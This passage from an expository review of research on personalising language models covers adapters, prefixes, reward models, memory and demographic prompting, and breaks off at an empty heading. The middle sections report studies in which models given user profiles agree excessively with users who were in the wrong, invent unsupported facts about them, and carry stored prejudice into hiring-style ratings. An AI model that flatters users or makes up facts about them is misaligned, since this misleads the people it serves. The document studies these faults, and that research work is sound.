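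Profile-to-PEFT (Tan et al., 2025) generates the adapter instead. It joins a written summary of the user's history to a few retrieved records and converts the text into a vector. A second network, called a hypernetwork, takes this vector and outputs the numbers in A and B for every layer. The hypernetwork is trained on many users so that the model, using the adapter generated for each user, predicts what that user wrote next.

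The hypernetwork generates an adapter in 0.57 seconds, but it first needs about seven and a half hours of training, so it saves time overall only after roughly 1,450 users. On average, the generated adapters did slightly better than OPPU, although OPPU had trained on each test user's own records. OPPU was clearly better at sorting news articles (0.781 against 0.716) and predicting star ratings.

The method depends on training data from similar users. Training on a more varied set of users improved the results, while adding more users of the same kinds hardly helped. Tan and colleagues also warn that someone might recover sensitive facts about a user from the generated weights, since the weights are a compressed form of the profile.

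### TAP-PER, a prefix with a weighted history

A prefix stores much less than an adapter. It is a short sequence of vectors that the model processes before the prompt, as if they were the first tokens. Training adjusts the vectors directly, so they need not correspond to words. UserAdapter, an early method in the survey by Liu and colleagues, learned one prefix for each user and left the shared model unchanged.

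A fixed prefix is the same for every request, but the journalist's article about cats might call for different habits than her article about divorce. To address this, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, developed TAP-PER for Llama-3.1-8B. It adds a second prefix that depends on the request. They first trained the model on each task with data from many users, then froze it and trained the parts that handle individuals.

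The system learns the first prefix, Pᵤ, from the journalist's history to represent her lasting habits. It has eight vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 32,768 in total.

The second prefix, P_q, comes from her past records. The system stores a vector zⱼ for each record j and computes another, z_q, for the new request. A small network compares the two and gives the record a relevance score sⱼ, from which the system subtracts two penalties for age:

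s̃ⱼ = sⱼ − λₜ log(1 + Δtⱼ) − λₒ log(1 + Δπⱼ)

Δtⱼ is the time since the record, and Δπⱼ is its distance from the request in the user's sequence of records. Training sets λₜ and λₒ, which control how fast old records lose influence. The scores then become weights that add up to 1:

αⱼ = exp(s̃ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(s̃ₖ)

The system averages the record vectors using these weights, and another network turns the average into the eight vectors of P_q. The system then adds the two prefixes and places the sum before the new article. A small adapter shared by all users helps the model use the prefix.

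Because the penalties are logarithms, a record's weight falls as a power of its age. If λₜ is 0.5, time is in days and the order penalty is off, a 3-day-old article's weight is multiplied by (1 + 3)^−0.5 = 0.5, and a 99-day-old article's by (1 + 99)^−0.5 = 0.1. If the two are equally relevant, the newer article counts five times as much, but the older one still contributes.

TAP-PER gives each user a prefix with about 1/130 as many parameters as OPPU's 4.2-million-parameter adapter. It also has 205 million parameters that all users share, so its total is smaller than OPPU's only once there are about 50 users. With 1,000 users, its total is 5.7% of OPPU's.

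These figures exclude the stored record vectors, which take up 8.2 megabytes for a user with 1,000 records. That is about the size of the adapter the prefix replaces, so the prefix saves little storage for people with very long histories. The saving in time is more dependable. Learning from 200 past headlines took 19 seconds, compared with 76 for OPPU, although PER-PCS took only 5.

A new user with some history but no trained prefix can still use P_q. In a test on such users, P_q raised film tagging accuracy from 0.607 to 0.627. Users with no history get the ordinary task model.

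### The methods on one model

Cao and colleagues ran all these methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives accuracy for citations, news categories and film tags, the average error in stars for ratings (lower is better), and ROUGE-1 for headlines and paper titles. The retrieval results use four records, and the adapter results use no extra records in the prompt.

| Method | Citations | News | Films | Rating error | Headlines | Titles |
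|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user data | 0.642 | 0.789 | 0.595 | 0.286 | 0.202 | 0.512 |
| Retrieval | 0.659 | 0.803 | 0.598 | 0.393 | 0.201 | 0.516 |
| Written profile | 0.683 | 0.787 | 0.592 | 0.304 | 0.193 | 0.491 |
| OPPU | 0.654 | 0.794 | 0.679 | 0.218 | 0.202 | 0.502 |
| PER-PCS | 0.626 | 0.748 | 0.440 | 0.393 | 0.188 | 0.457 |
| Profile-to-PEFT | 0.724 | 0.803 | 0.645 | 0.201 | 0.209 | 0.495 |
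| TAP-PER | 0.732 | 0.838 | 0.751 | 0.170 | 0.219 | 0.538 |

TAP-PER leads in every column, but its margins vary widely. On film tagging, it gets about 16 more films right per hundred than the model without user data. Most of this gain comes from the user prefix, since accuracy drops to 0.657 without it but only to 0.733 without the request-dependent prefix. For star ratings, the request-dependent prefix matters more. On citations, TAP-PER beats Profile-to-PEFT by only one question out of 123.

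The poor results for retrieval and written profiles warrant some caution. Cao and colleagues describe these methods as leaving the model's parameters unmodified. If that means the methods ran on Llama without the task training, part of their deficit comes from the missing training rather than the user data. Retrieval also did much better in the OPPU experiments on Llama 2, where four records raised film tagging accuracy from 0.478 to 0.622. Adding a retrieved record to OPPU helped with films in those experiments but lowered its accuracy from 0.679 to 0.542 in Cao and colleagues' version. In each comparison, the researchers were proposing a new method, and that method won. When Cao and colleagues switched to a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, retrieval beat TAP-PER on paper titles.

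### Why the gains in written text look small

User data raised the main score, ROUGE-1, only from 0.202 to 0.219. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated text shares with the person's own text. It is usually calculated as twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. A related score, ROUGE-L, counts only shared words that appear in the same order.

LaMP's headlines average about ten words. If two ten-word headlines score 0.202, they share about 2.02 words, and if they score 0.219, they share about 2.19. User data therefore added roughly one more matching word for every six headlines.

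A headline can suit its author and still score badly when the score measures shared words. Suppose the journalist wrote "Why Your Cat Ignores You". The flat "Why a Cat Ignores Its Owner" shares three words with it and scores 0.55. "Does Fluffy Even Like You?" is closer to her joking style, but shares only "you" and scores 0.2. Many of the shared words come from the topic, which the model can get from the article without knowing who wrote it. Film tagging has only 15 possible answers, so a better guess about the user leads to a correct answer more often than it does with headlines.

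Salemi and colleagues acknowledge that such measures leave the user out of the evaluation. The small rise means that the model came slightly closer to the journalist's wording. Finding out whether she would notice or prefer the difference requires asking people.

### Choosing between answers with a reward model

All the methods so far learn from what the user wrote. A reward model learns from what the user prefers. It takes a request x, an answer y and a user u, and returns a score r(x, y, u). Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, define the goal as finding, for each user, the way of answering πᵤ that earns the highest average score:

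πᵤ* = arg max E[r(x, y, u)], with y drawn from πᵤ

Developers can train the language model towards this goal. They can also leave it unchanged, have it write several answers and return the one with the highest score (best-of-N sampling).

The scores come from pairs of answers between which the user has chosen. If u preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the standard Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability

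P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺, u) − r(x, y⁻, u))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices more probable.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes a compact version called LoRe. All users share a few directions along which answers can differ, and each user has a short list of weights, wᵤ, for how much they care about each direction. Suppose there are two directions, playfulness and information, and the journalist's weights are 1 and 0.5. She compares "Does Fluffy Even Like You?" with "Study Examines Why Cats Ignore Owners". The first is 2 points more playful and 1 point less informative, so the difference in reward is

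1 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.5

and the model gives her a probability of σ(1.5) = 0.82 of choosing the playful headline. If she does choose it, training moves her weights a little further towards playfulness. The step is proportional to 1 − 0.82 = 0.18, so a choice the model had thought unlikely would move them more.

For a science magazine editor with weights of −0.5 and 0.5, the difference would be −1.5 and the probability only 0.18. A single reward model trained on one choice from each user would predict 50% for both. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates this problem with a similar pair of users.

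The scores have no fixed zero. *PerSPL* (2026) notes that adding the same amount to all of a user's scores for one request leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so scores of 1.5 and 0 give the same predictions as 101.5 and 100. This does not affect the ranking of several headlines for one article, but a rule such as "show nothing below 2" would be meaningless without further calibration.

LoRe stores only a few numbers per user, but best-of-N sampling takes a lot of compute at request time because the model must write eight headlines to choose among eight. Developers could also train the reward model on the choices of the journalist's readers rather than her own. The same procedure would then fit her headlines to an audience, though LaMP does not test this.

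It is difficult to collect enough choices. An archive contains the headlines that the journalist published but usually not the ones she rejected. Xie and colleagues note that most people give too little feedback for a model to learn from them alone, so methods often borrow from users with similar preferences. In tests for *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best current reward models struggled to predict individual preferences. Reward models that did better on the benchmark also led to better personalised text, both when they selected among finished answers and when developers used them in training.

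## What a user profile improves and what errors it adds

LaMP scores measure how closely a model's output matches what a person wrote, but that person might still prefer the generic version. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 ChatGPT users to compare answers to their own past requests. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer that used their stored data in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer written without it in 41.9%. They found the two about equally good in the other 19.4%.

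### Asking users about their own memories

Each participant ran a prompt in their ChatGPT account to extract a short profile, preferences on ten topics and 100 recent requests. They could edit the profile, and they added events from the past month. For each request, the researchers' system looked up nine entries from this material. One of three models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5) then answered the request twice, once with the entries and once without.

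A language model examined each participant's 100 pairs of answers, and for the comparisons the researchers kept only the 15 pairs in which the memories had made the largest well-supported difference. The percentages therefore describe requests where memory changes the answer a lot, and readers can infer little from them about the other 85.

After removing incomplete or careless responses, the researchers had 821 judgments. Even if all of them had come from ordinary instructions, a gap of 3.2 points would be only about one standard error, so the result is best read as a tie. The result changed when the researchers varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

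| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

People's own judgments were also unstable. Ten participants repeated some comparisons three days later and chose the same answer in 68% of them. When they had originally called one answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time.

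### Where memory helped

The strongest evidence for memory comes from the results for individual models. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory to those without by 48.1% to 36.5%, and GPT-5.2's by 44.1% to 34.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred the answers without memory by 59.5% to 30.7%. All three models had the same kind of data, so the benefit seems to depend heavily on how a model uses it. However, these figures don't quite fit the overall result of 38.7% for memory and 19.4% ties, because no mix of the three models gives both percentages.

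*MemUse* (2026) compared seven memory set-ups for a chatbot that people used over many sessions. Those with more capacity were much better at retrieving facts from earlier sessions, but their users were no more satisfied. In the 48 sessions where users themselves referred back to an earlier chat, satisfaction was higher when the system could work the remembered information naturally into a reply. Satisfaction was not linked to the system's ability to answer direct questions about past chats.

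Across 1,270 rated sessions, users who returned to earlier topics were less satisfied when they had to write longer messages. The researchers attribute this to users repeating things the chatbot had lost. These are correlations, and 48 sessions is a small number, but memory plausibly helps most when users have shown that they want the chatbot to remember.

### Why automatic scores are a poor guide

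Developers often have a language model judge an assistant's answers instead of asking users. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested such judges on 291 pairs of answers, one written with memory and one without, where participants had a clear preference. Participants chose the answer with memory in 45% of the pairs. GPT-5.2, with the participant's memories in its prompt, chose it in 67%, and a reward model called Skywork chose it in 81%. Neither predicted participants' choices much better than always picking the answer without memory, which was right 55% of the time. Tuning an assistant on these judges' choices would probably make it use personal data more than its users want.

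The researchers then trained a simple predictor on participants' choices, and it reached 72.8% accuracy on people outside the training data. Extra headings and greater length most favoured the answer with memory. Relevant memories also helped, while unwarranted assumptions about the user made participants less likely to choose it. Some of the apparent preference for memory may therefore be a preference for longer, better-organised answers.

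Writing style is even harder to score. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, tested common measures on 636 examples from eight kinds of writing, including emails, news, lyrics and blogs. Each measure received a sample of an author's text and had to pick which of two other texts was closer in style. The researchers tried three versions of the task:

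- The wrong text came from another author and another kind of writing, such as a news report when the sample was a blog post.
- The wrong text came from another author of the same kind of writing.
- A language model wrote both texts in response to the same request, but saw a sample of the author's writing for only one of them.

The table gives the share of correct choices, where guessing would score 50%. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, much like the ROUGE scores used with LaMP. StyleDistance compares vectors that another model has learned to associate with style.

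| Measure | Different kinds of writing | Different authors | Personalised or generic model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |

The last column matters most for personalisation, and every measure did worst there. GPT-4.1's lead over BLEU in that column was not statistically significant. Combining several measures raised accuracy only to about 70%. The two texts answered the same request and shared the model's usual writing patterns, so there were few differences to detect.

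The test is also valid only if the personalised text is closer to the author's style, which it may not be. When Jangra and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the model often left out an author's ellipses, unusual capitalisation and slang. A low score could mean that the measure failed to detect the style or that the model never reproduced it. Human judges don't resolve this either, since their agreement was 0.78 on content, 0.64 on style and only 0.40 on which text would be more useful.

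### Irrelevant references, narrowed choice and excessive agreement

A user may prefer the generic answer because they noticed a specific fault in the personalised one. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured three such faults with the PRISK test. They gave 13 models about 3,000 manually checked cases under four conditions: no user data, a profile, retrieved memories, or both a profile and memories.

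Each profile listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The memories were invented conversations on topics related to the request, but none contained the answer. Including or omitting the profile and the memories independently shows which causes an error.

A user profile can lead a model to add irrelevant personal details, even when a question has the same answer for everyone. When a retired police officer asked how gross domestic product differs from gross national product, Claude Haiku 4.5 defined both correctly but then compared them to crime statistics because of his former job. When a user who had inherited money from a grandparent asked what liquidity means in finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro began by offering condolences. A language model rated each answer from 1 (full of irrelevant personal details) to 5 (none), and the researchers converted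 the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

**Narrowed choice.** A profile can also lead a model to leave out options the user would have found useful. The researchers combined 50 personas with 100 open-ended requests for advice and pooled the options that models had suggested to all the personas. They then marked which of these would be useful to each persona. If A is the set of useful options and C is the set that the model recommends, then

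useful-item recall = |C ∩ A| / |A|

Recall is the share of all the useful options that the model recommended. In one example, the pool had 39 options, of which 23 were useful to a particular persona. Over 20 sampled answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended ten options, nine of them useful, so its recall was 9/23, or 39%. The problem is that the same model's recall is higher when it has no user data. A low score alone is not necessarily a fault, since few people want a list of 23 suggestions.

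The part on excessive agreement used Reddit posts by people who, according to other forum members, had behaved badly, along with invented questions on which the user had a stated preference. A language model compared each answer with a general one and rated how far it had moved towards the user's view, giving higher scores to answers that moved less.

The table shows averages over the 13 models, calculated from their individual scores. All three scales run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

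| User data in the prompt | Freedom from irrelevant references | Useful-item recall | Resistance to excessive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Profile only | 50.9 | 43.5 | 30.9 |
| Memories only | 95.4 | 55.0 | 67.3 |
| Both | 54.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |

Before rounding, the drops from the first row to the last are 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percentage points, although the paper's summary calls them percentages of degradation. They measure different things. The 41.7 is the drop in the share of useful options that models recommended, from 81% without user data to 40% with it. The other two are drops in average ratings that were converted from a five-point scale. On the original scale, the rating for irrelevant references fell from 5.0 to 3.2, and the one for agreement fell from 4.5 to 2.0. None of the three figures is the share of answers that contained an error.

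The profile causes most of the harm. In a statistical analysis, it lowered the five-point rating for irrelevant references by 2.05, while memories had no detectable effect. For excessive agreement, the profile lowered the rating by 2.08 and memories lowered it by 0.56. Adding both did less harm than the sum of their separate effects. The set-up explains part of the difference between profile and memories, because the profile went into every prompt, while a separate step retrieved memories only for requests it classified as needing them.

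The profile and the memories both narrowed the choice of options, but the size of this effect is uncertain. The table implies a loss of 38 points from the profile and 26 from memories, while the statistical analysis estimates losses of only 5.5 and 2.5 points.

Reversing the user's stated preference in the profile switched 94.8% of the answers to the opposite side. However, the model's agreement with the user rarely depended on one particular kind of user. In a follow-up test, for 58% of the requests, at least three quarters of the personas tested led the model to agree.

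Irrelevant references seem fairly easy to fix. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to consider first whether the user data was necessary, its score with both components rose from 15.6 to 91.0, but its useful-item recall rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%. A model can evidently stop mentioning a user's circumstances while they still limit what it suggests.

PRISK is a stress test, with unusually complete profiles and many requests that the researchers wrote to elicit personalisation. The judges were language models, though six human annotators agreed with them in 84% to 90% of a sample of 102 records. The annotators' ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to the measured errors, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a comforting remark that is out of place in a finance lesson may be welcome from a companion chatbot.

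### Agreement with real users

PRISK used invented conversations, while *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used real ones from 38 US students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 requests each over two weeks. Sycophancy means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them.

The researchers gave five models ten descriptions of everyday conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each description ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's chat history, or with a memory profile condensed from that history. The last two columns show changes in percentage points.

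| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For Gemini, Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini, the condensed profile raised sycophancy much more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated conversations of the same length also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

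Results from PRISK suggest that developers have not solved the problem, despite the result for GPT 5.1, the newest model in the study. The later GPT-5.4 scored 76.2 on PRISK for resistance to excessive agreement without user data and 20.5 with a profile and memories. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, since PRISK also covers matters of opinion and rates how far an answer shifts.

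Jain and colleagues also studied whether models repeat a user's political views. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's chat history. The students rated on a four-point scale how closely each explanation matched their views. Adding the history made no significant difference to the ratings on average. However, ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing.

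### Invented facts about the user

A profile can also be wrong about the user. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models just three facts about each of 150 invented people, such as a job, a hobby and a recent event. The models then performed six tasks for each person, including choosing a birthday gift, writing a dating profile and describing the person's home. A separate language model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims into four types. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with this model 95% of the time about whether a claim had adequate support.

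For the average model, 25.9% of the claims restated what the person had said and about 32.5% were reasonable inferences. The other 41.6% had no adequate support. Of all claims, 31.1% were pure invention and 10.5% were stereotypes, such as giving a software engineer a modern, functional apartment. The unsupported share ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for Qwen3-8B. A claim counted as unsupported even if it was true of the fictional person, because the model could not have known that.

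The rate depended heavily on the task. It was 27% for choosing a gift, where a model could suggest climbing equipment for a climber, and 58% for describing a home the person had said nothing about. For letters of recommendation it was 48%, mostly because the models made up the specific achievements such letters need. Some of these tasks are impossible without invention, so 41.6% is not an estimate of how often chatbots invent facts in ordinary conversations.

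When the researchers asked the models only to list what they could infer from the three facts, the same judge found errors in just 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences. The high error rates in the other tasks therefore seem to come mostly from having to produce a complete text, and less from an inability to tell evidence from guesswork.

An invented detail in one gift suggestion does little harm, but it could affect many later answers if the assistant saves it. In a pilot with only two people, the models updated a stored profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the last. The instructions encouraged this growth by telling the models to keep earlier attributes. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" for one user even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

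### Wrong answers to factual questions

User data can also change a model's answer to a question that has nothing to do with the user. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, define a factual error caused by personalisation as a case where both of these conditions hold:

arg max p(y | x, u) ≠ y* and arg max p(y | x) = y*

Here x is the question, u is the user data and y* is the correct answer. The definition covers cases where the model's most probable answer is right without the user data and wrong with it. A count of these cases leaves out any errors that the user data corrects, so it does not show whether the model became less accurate overall.

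The researchers built a set of 1,000 questions for 500 users. Half the questions required information from the user's past chats. The other half were factual questions chosen to resemble those chats without being answerable from them. The researchers tested three models from 2024, the largest with 14 billion parameters, and four ways of supplying the chat history. Accuracy on the factual questions ranged from 9% to 40%.

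The models could have answered many more of these questions correctly without the influence of the user's history. In one set-up, Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved chats got 8.8% of the factual questions right. Accuracy rose to 80.8% when the researchers detected likely errors and removed the history's effect on the model's internal activity. On questions that needed the history, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 35.6% to 25.6%. The system could not perfectly distinguish these questions from the ones where the history did harm.

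The prompts contributed a lot to these very low scores by telling the model to answer "based on the relevant chat history" even when the history was irrelevant. The researchers also selected questions that were likely to cause confusion. Newer models did much better on ordinary test questions in PRISK. When Wang and colleagues added a profile to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge, accuracy fell by at most 4.3%.

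Sun, Zhan and colleagues also simulated the effect on learners, using small language models in place of human students. These students asked larger models, acting as teachers, to explain facts the students did not know. Students whose teacher had access to a user's history gave fewer correct answers afterwards, with an average drop of 10.5%. However, the ordinary teacher had instructions to explain each answer in detail, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher had to answer concisely from the chat history. The shorter explanations may account for some of the drop.

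### Prejudice stored in memory

An assistant's memory can preserve a user's prejudices as well as the model's mistaken guesses. Suppose a user asks for help with a schedule and complains that an older colleague is too slow to learn the new software, and the assistant stores the exchange. Months later, the user asks it to rate a job applicant in her sixties. If the assistant retrieves the complaint as relevant background, it may score her lower despite her excellent qualifications.

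*How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this happens by combining six models with three memory systems. Each simulated user sent 100 requests drawn from a set of academic and reasoning questions. Another model rewrote some of these to include a prejudiced remark, in which the user might blame a personal setback on a group, express patronising concern about its members, or present a stereotype as a statistical fact. The question remained answerable, and the exchange went into memory.

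After every 20 requests, the researchers paused the conversation and tested the assistant on decisions from a set of 3,776 scenarios. It answered with a number from 0 to 100, such as a salary percentile or a rating of how well someone would fit into a team. Versions of a scenario differed in only one attribute, such as age, religion or disability, so a systematic difference in scores indicated bias. The assistant could consult its memory during the tests, but the system did not save the test questions, so testing did not affect later results.

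Bias grew as the conversations continued, and prejudice about one attribute spread to decisions involving others. A general instruction to be fair had a limited and short-lived effect. Attaching a fairness label to each exchange before storing it reduced the growth in bias by more than 50% and its spread by more than 40%. This supports the view that the stored exchanges were a major cause.

The researchers deliberately inserted the prejudice and controlled how often it appeared. They showed that a biased remark stored in an assistant's memory can influence an unrelated decision. But ordinary users may express such views less often, and an assistant that stores only selected facts might never save them.

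## Asking a model to write or judge as a demographic group

Sociodemographic prompting means telling a language model to answer as, or for, a member of a named demographic group. For example, a company could tell a model "You are a Black woman, 30 years old" and ask how it would react to an advertisement, which costs far less than recruiting Black women of that age and asking them. Researchers use the method to pilot surveys, simulate societies and label text as polite or offensive. They hope that a model trained on the writing of millions of people has learned how members of different groups think and speak, and that a short label will bring out what it has learned about one group.

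The profiles in the previous section described a user the model was helping. In this section, the demographic label describes a person the model is asked to imitate, so the test is whether real members of the group would give similar answers.

### Early results

Early results were mixed. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to simulate human survey samples, and *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the successes. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported two problems with models' answers to opinion surveys. Models given no demographic label agreed with some groups more than others. Chat models given a label put most of their probability on a single answer, although real members of the group disagreed with one another.

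Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, tested seven models on seven datasets. Labels changed the models' answers and sometimes improved them, but the researchers advised thorough testing before anyone relied on the technique. Hu and Collier found only a slight improvement, mostly on texts that divided the human annotators (the people who rate or label texts), according to Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*

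### Measuring the distance between a model and a group

A model can match a group's average rating and still misrepresent its members. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, therefore compared the full spread of ratings. They tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on the intimacy of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments and the politeness of work emails. The human ratings came from 971 annotators who stated their gender, age, race and education. The paper reports 43,402 judgments in total, but its counts for the three tasks add up to 47,740.

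Each model received a text and five options, from A ("not offensive at all") to E ("very offensive"). The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to each option. The table shows one example for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, an angry comment about men who pass laws on women's bodies.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four men | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Four women | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
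| Model, no label | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Model, "man" | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Model, "woman" | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The earth mover's distance (EMD) treats each row as a pile of earth spread over five places. It is the smallest amount of work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. For an ordered scale, there is a shortcut. Add up each row from the left, and sum the gaps between the running totals:

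EMD(p, q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

P₂, for example, is the model's probability for A and B together, and Q₂ is the group's share for the same two options. The largest possible distance is 4, when one row has everything at A and the other has everything at E. The similarity score turns this into a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

s = 1 − EMD / 4

Without a label, the model's running totals are 0, 0.07, 0.47 and 0.99, and the men's are 0, 0.50, 1 and 1. The gaps are 0, 0.43, 0.53 and 0.01, which add up to 0.97, so s = 1 − 0.97/4 ≈ 0.76. With the label "man", the gaps are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which add up to 0.35, so s rises to 0.91.

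For women, the gaps without a label are 0.50, 0.43, 0.28 and 0.24, which gives s ≈ 0.64. With the label "woman", the gaps are 0.34, 0.47, 0.24 and 0.25, and s rises only to about 0.67.

If the options count as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, the men and the women have the same average rating, 0.375. The label "man" moved the model's average from 0.62 to 0.36, close to the men's average. The label "woman" moved it to 0.05, which is further from the women's average than the unlabelled 0.62 was. The score s still rose a little because two of the four women had chosen A. The other two had found the comment somewhat or very offensive, and the model gave almost no probability to those answers.

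### Whose ratings models reproduce without a label

Four people per group are too few to support a conclusion, but the same calculation over thousands of texts shows which groups a model matches best. Without a label, models came closest to White and college-educated annotators. Instruction tuning is the extra training that turns a plain text predictor, called a base model, into an assistant that follows requests. Among instruction-tuned models, s was on average 0.047 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators, a difference of 0.19 in EMD. This is equivalent to about a fifth of the probability lying one step further from where it should be.

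For base models the gap was 0.089, but much of it arose because fewer Black and Asian annotators had rated each text, and one person's ratings are harder to match than the spread-out ratings of five. To check this, Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text. The gaps for base models shrank sharply, and a few reversed. The racial gaps for instruction-tuned models also shrank, but none disappeared.

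The closer match with college graduates is less consistent. When rating offensiveness, nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models came closest to annotators with a high-school education or less. Gender made almost no difference.

These annotators all lived in the United States. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared models with annotators from several world regions. Across datasets, the models' judgments were consistently furthest from those of men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and closest to those of women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. A company that uses an unlabelled model as a neutral rater therefore favours some people's judgments over others'.

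### What the label changes

Adding a label improved 10 of the 11 base models. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, left two unchanged and made the other five worse, so the average effect was close to zero.

The average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. For instruction-tuned models, labels improved the match with White annotators, men, and people with a high-school or college education. They worsened it for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with graduate degrees. The match fell most for Black annotators, by 0.033. Most of the decline occurred on offensiveness, where s fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and by 0.087 for Black women.

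Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that labels move models towards majority groups and away from minority groups. This fits the results for race but fits the other results only loosely, since people with graduate degrees are not a disadvantaged minority. On politeness, the labels did not harm any minority group.

The next table shows why labels fail. For each group and task, it gives two numbers. The first is how far the average rating from the group's real annotators differed from the average across all annotators. The second is how much the group's label changed the ratings of instruction-tuned models. Ratings run from 0 to 1. If a label worked perfectly, the two numbers would be equal.

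| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: effect of label | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: effect of label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.027 | +0.029 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 | +0.005 | +0.020 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 | +0.001 | +0.009 |

Black annotators found the comments more offensive than average, and the label exaggerated this difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the label "woman" raised the models' ratings by 0.039. This looks like the stereotype that women take offence more easily, although the same label had the opposite effect in the worked example.

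Every label in the table raised the politeness ratings. Without a label, the models rated the emails much lower than people did (0.38 against 0.58), so almost any increase brought their ratings closer to the human ones. Only 5 of the 11 labels tested moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. A label can therefore improve the score without adding accurate information about the group.

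### Is instruction tuning the cause?

Eleven of the models were available in both base and instruction-tuned versions. Labels improved the base versions' match with every group, but they improved the tuned versions' match with some groups and worsened it with others. Instruction tuning may therefore be a source of the unequal effects. However, without labels, the base models rated comments as more offensive than people did, and most labels lowered their ratings. The labels may have corrected this general tendency, as they may have done with politeness, so the improvement is weak evidence that base models represent the groups better.

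Training changes the effects of labels unevenly. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how 57 attributes shifted the answers of seven open models before and after such training. The average effect after training was between 0.76 and 4.96 times its earlier size. In one model, OLMo-3, the first stage of training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

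Zhou and colleagues also compared models with human surveys. The trained version's answers always changed more in response to labels, but they sometimes fitted the surveys worse. Correcting the model's overconfidence removed most of this disadvantage but did not fix errors about which group was more likely to give a certain answer. A large change in response to a label is therefore not evidence that the model represents the group accurately.

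### Longer descriptions

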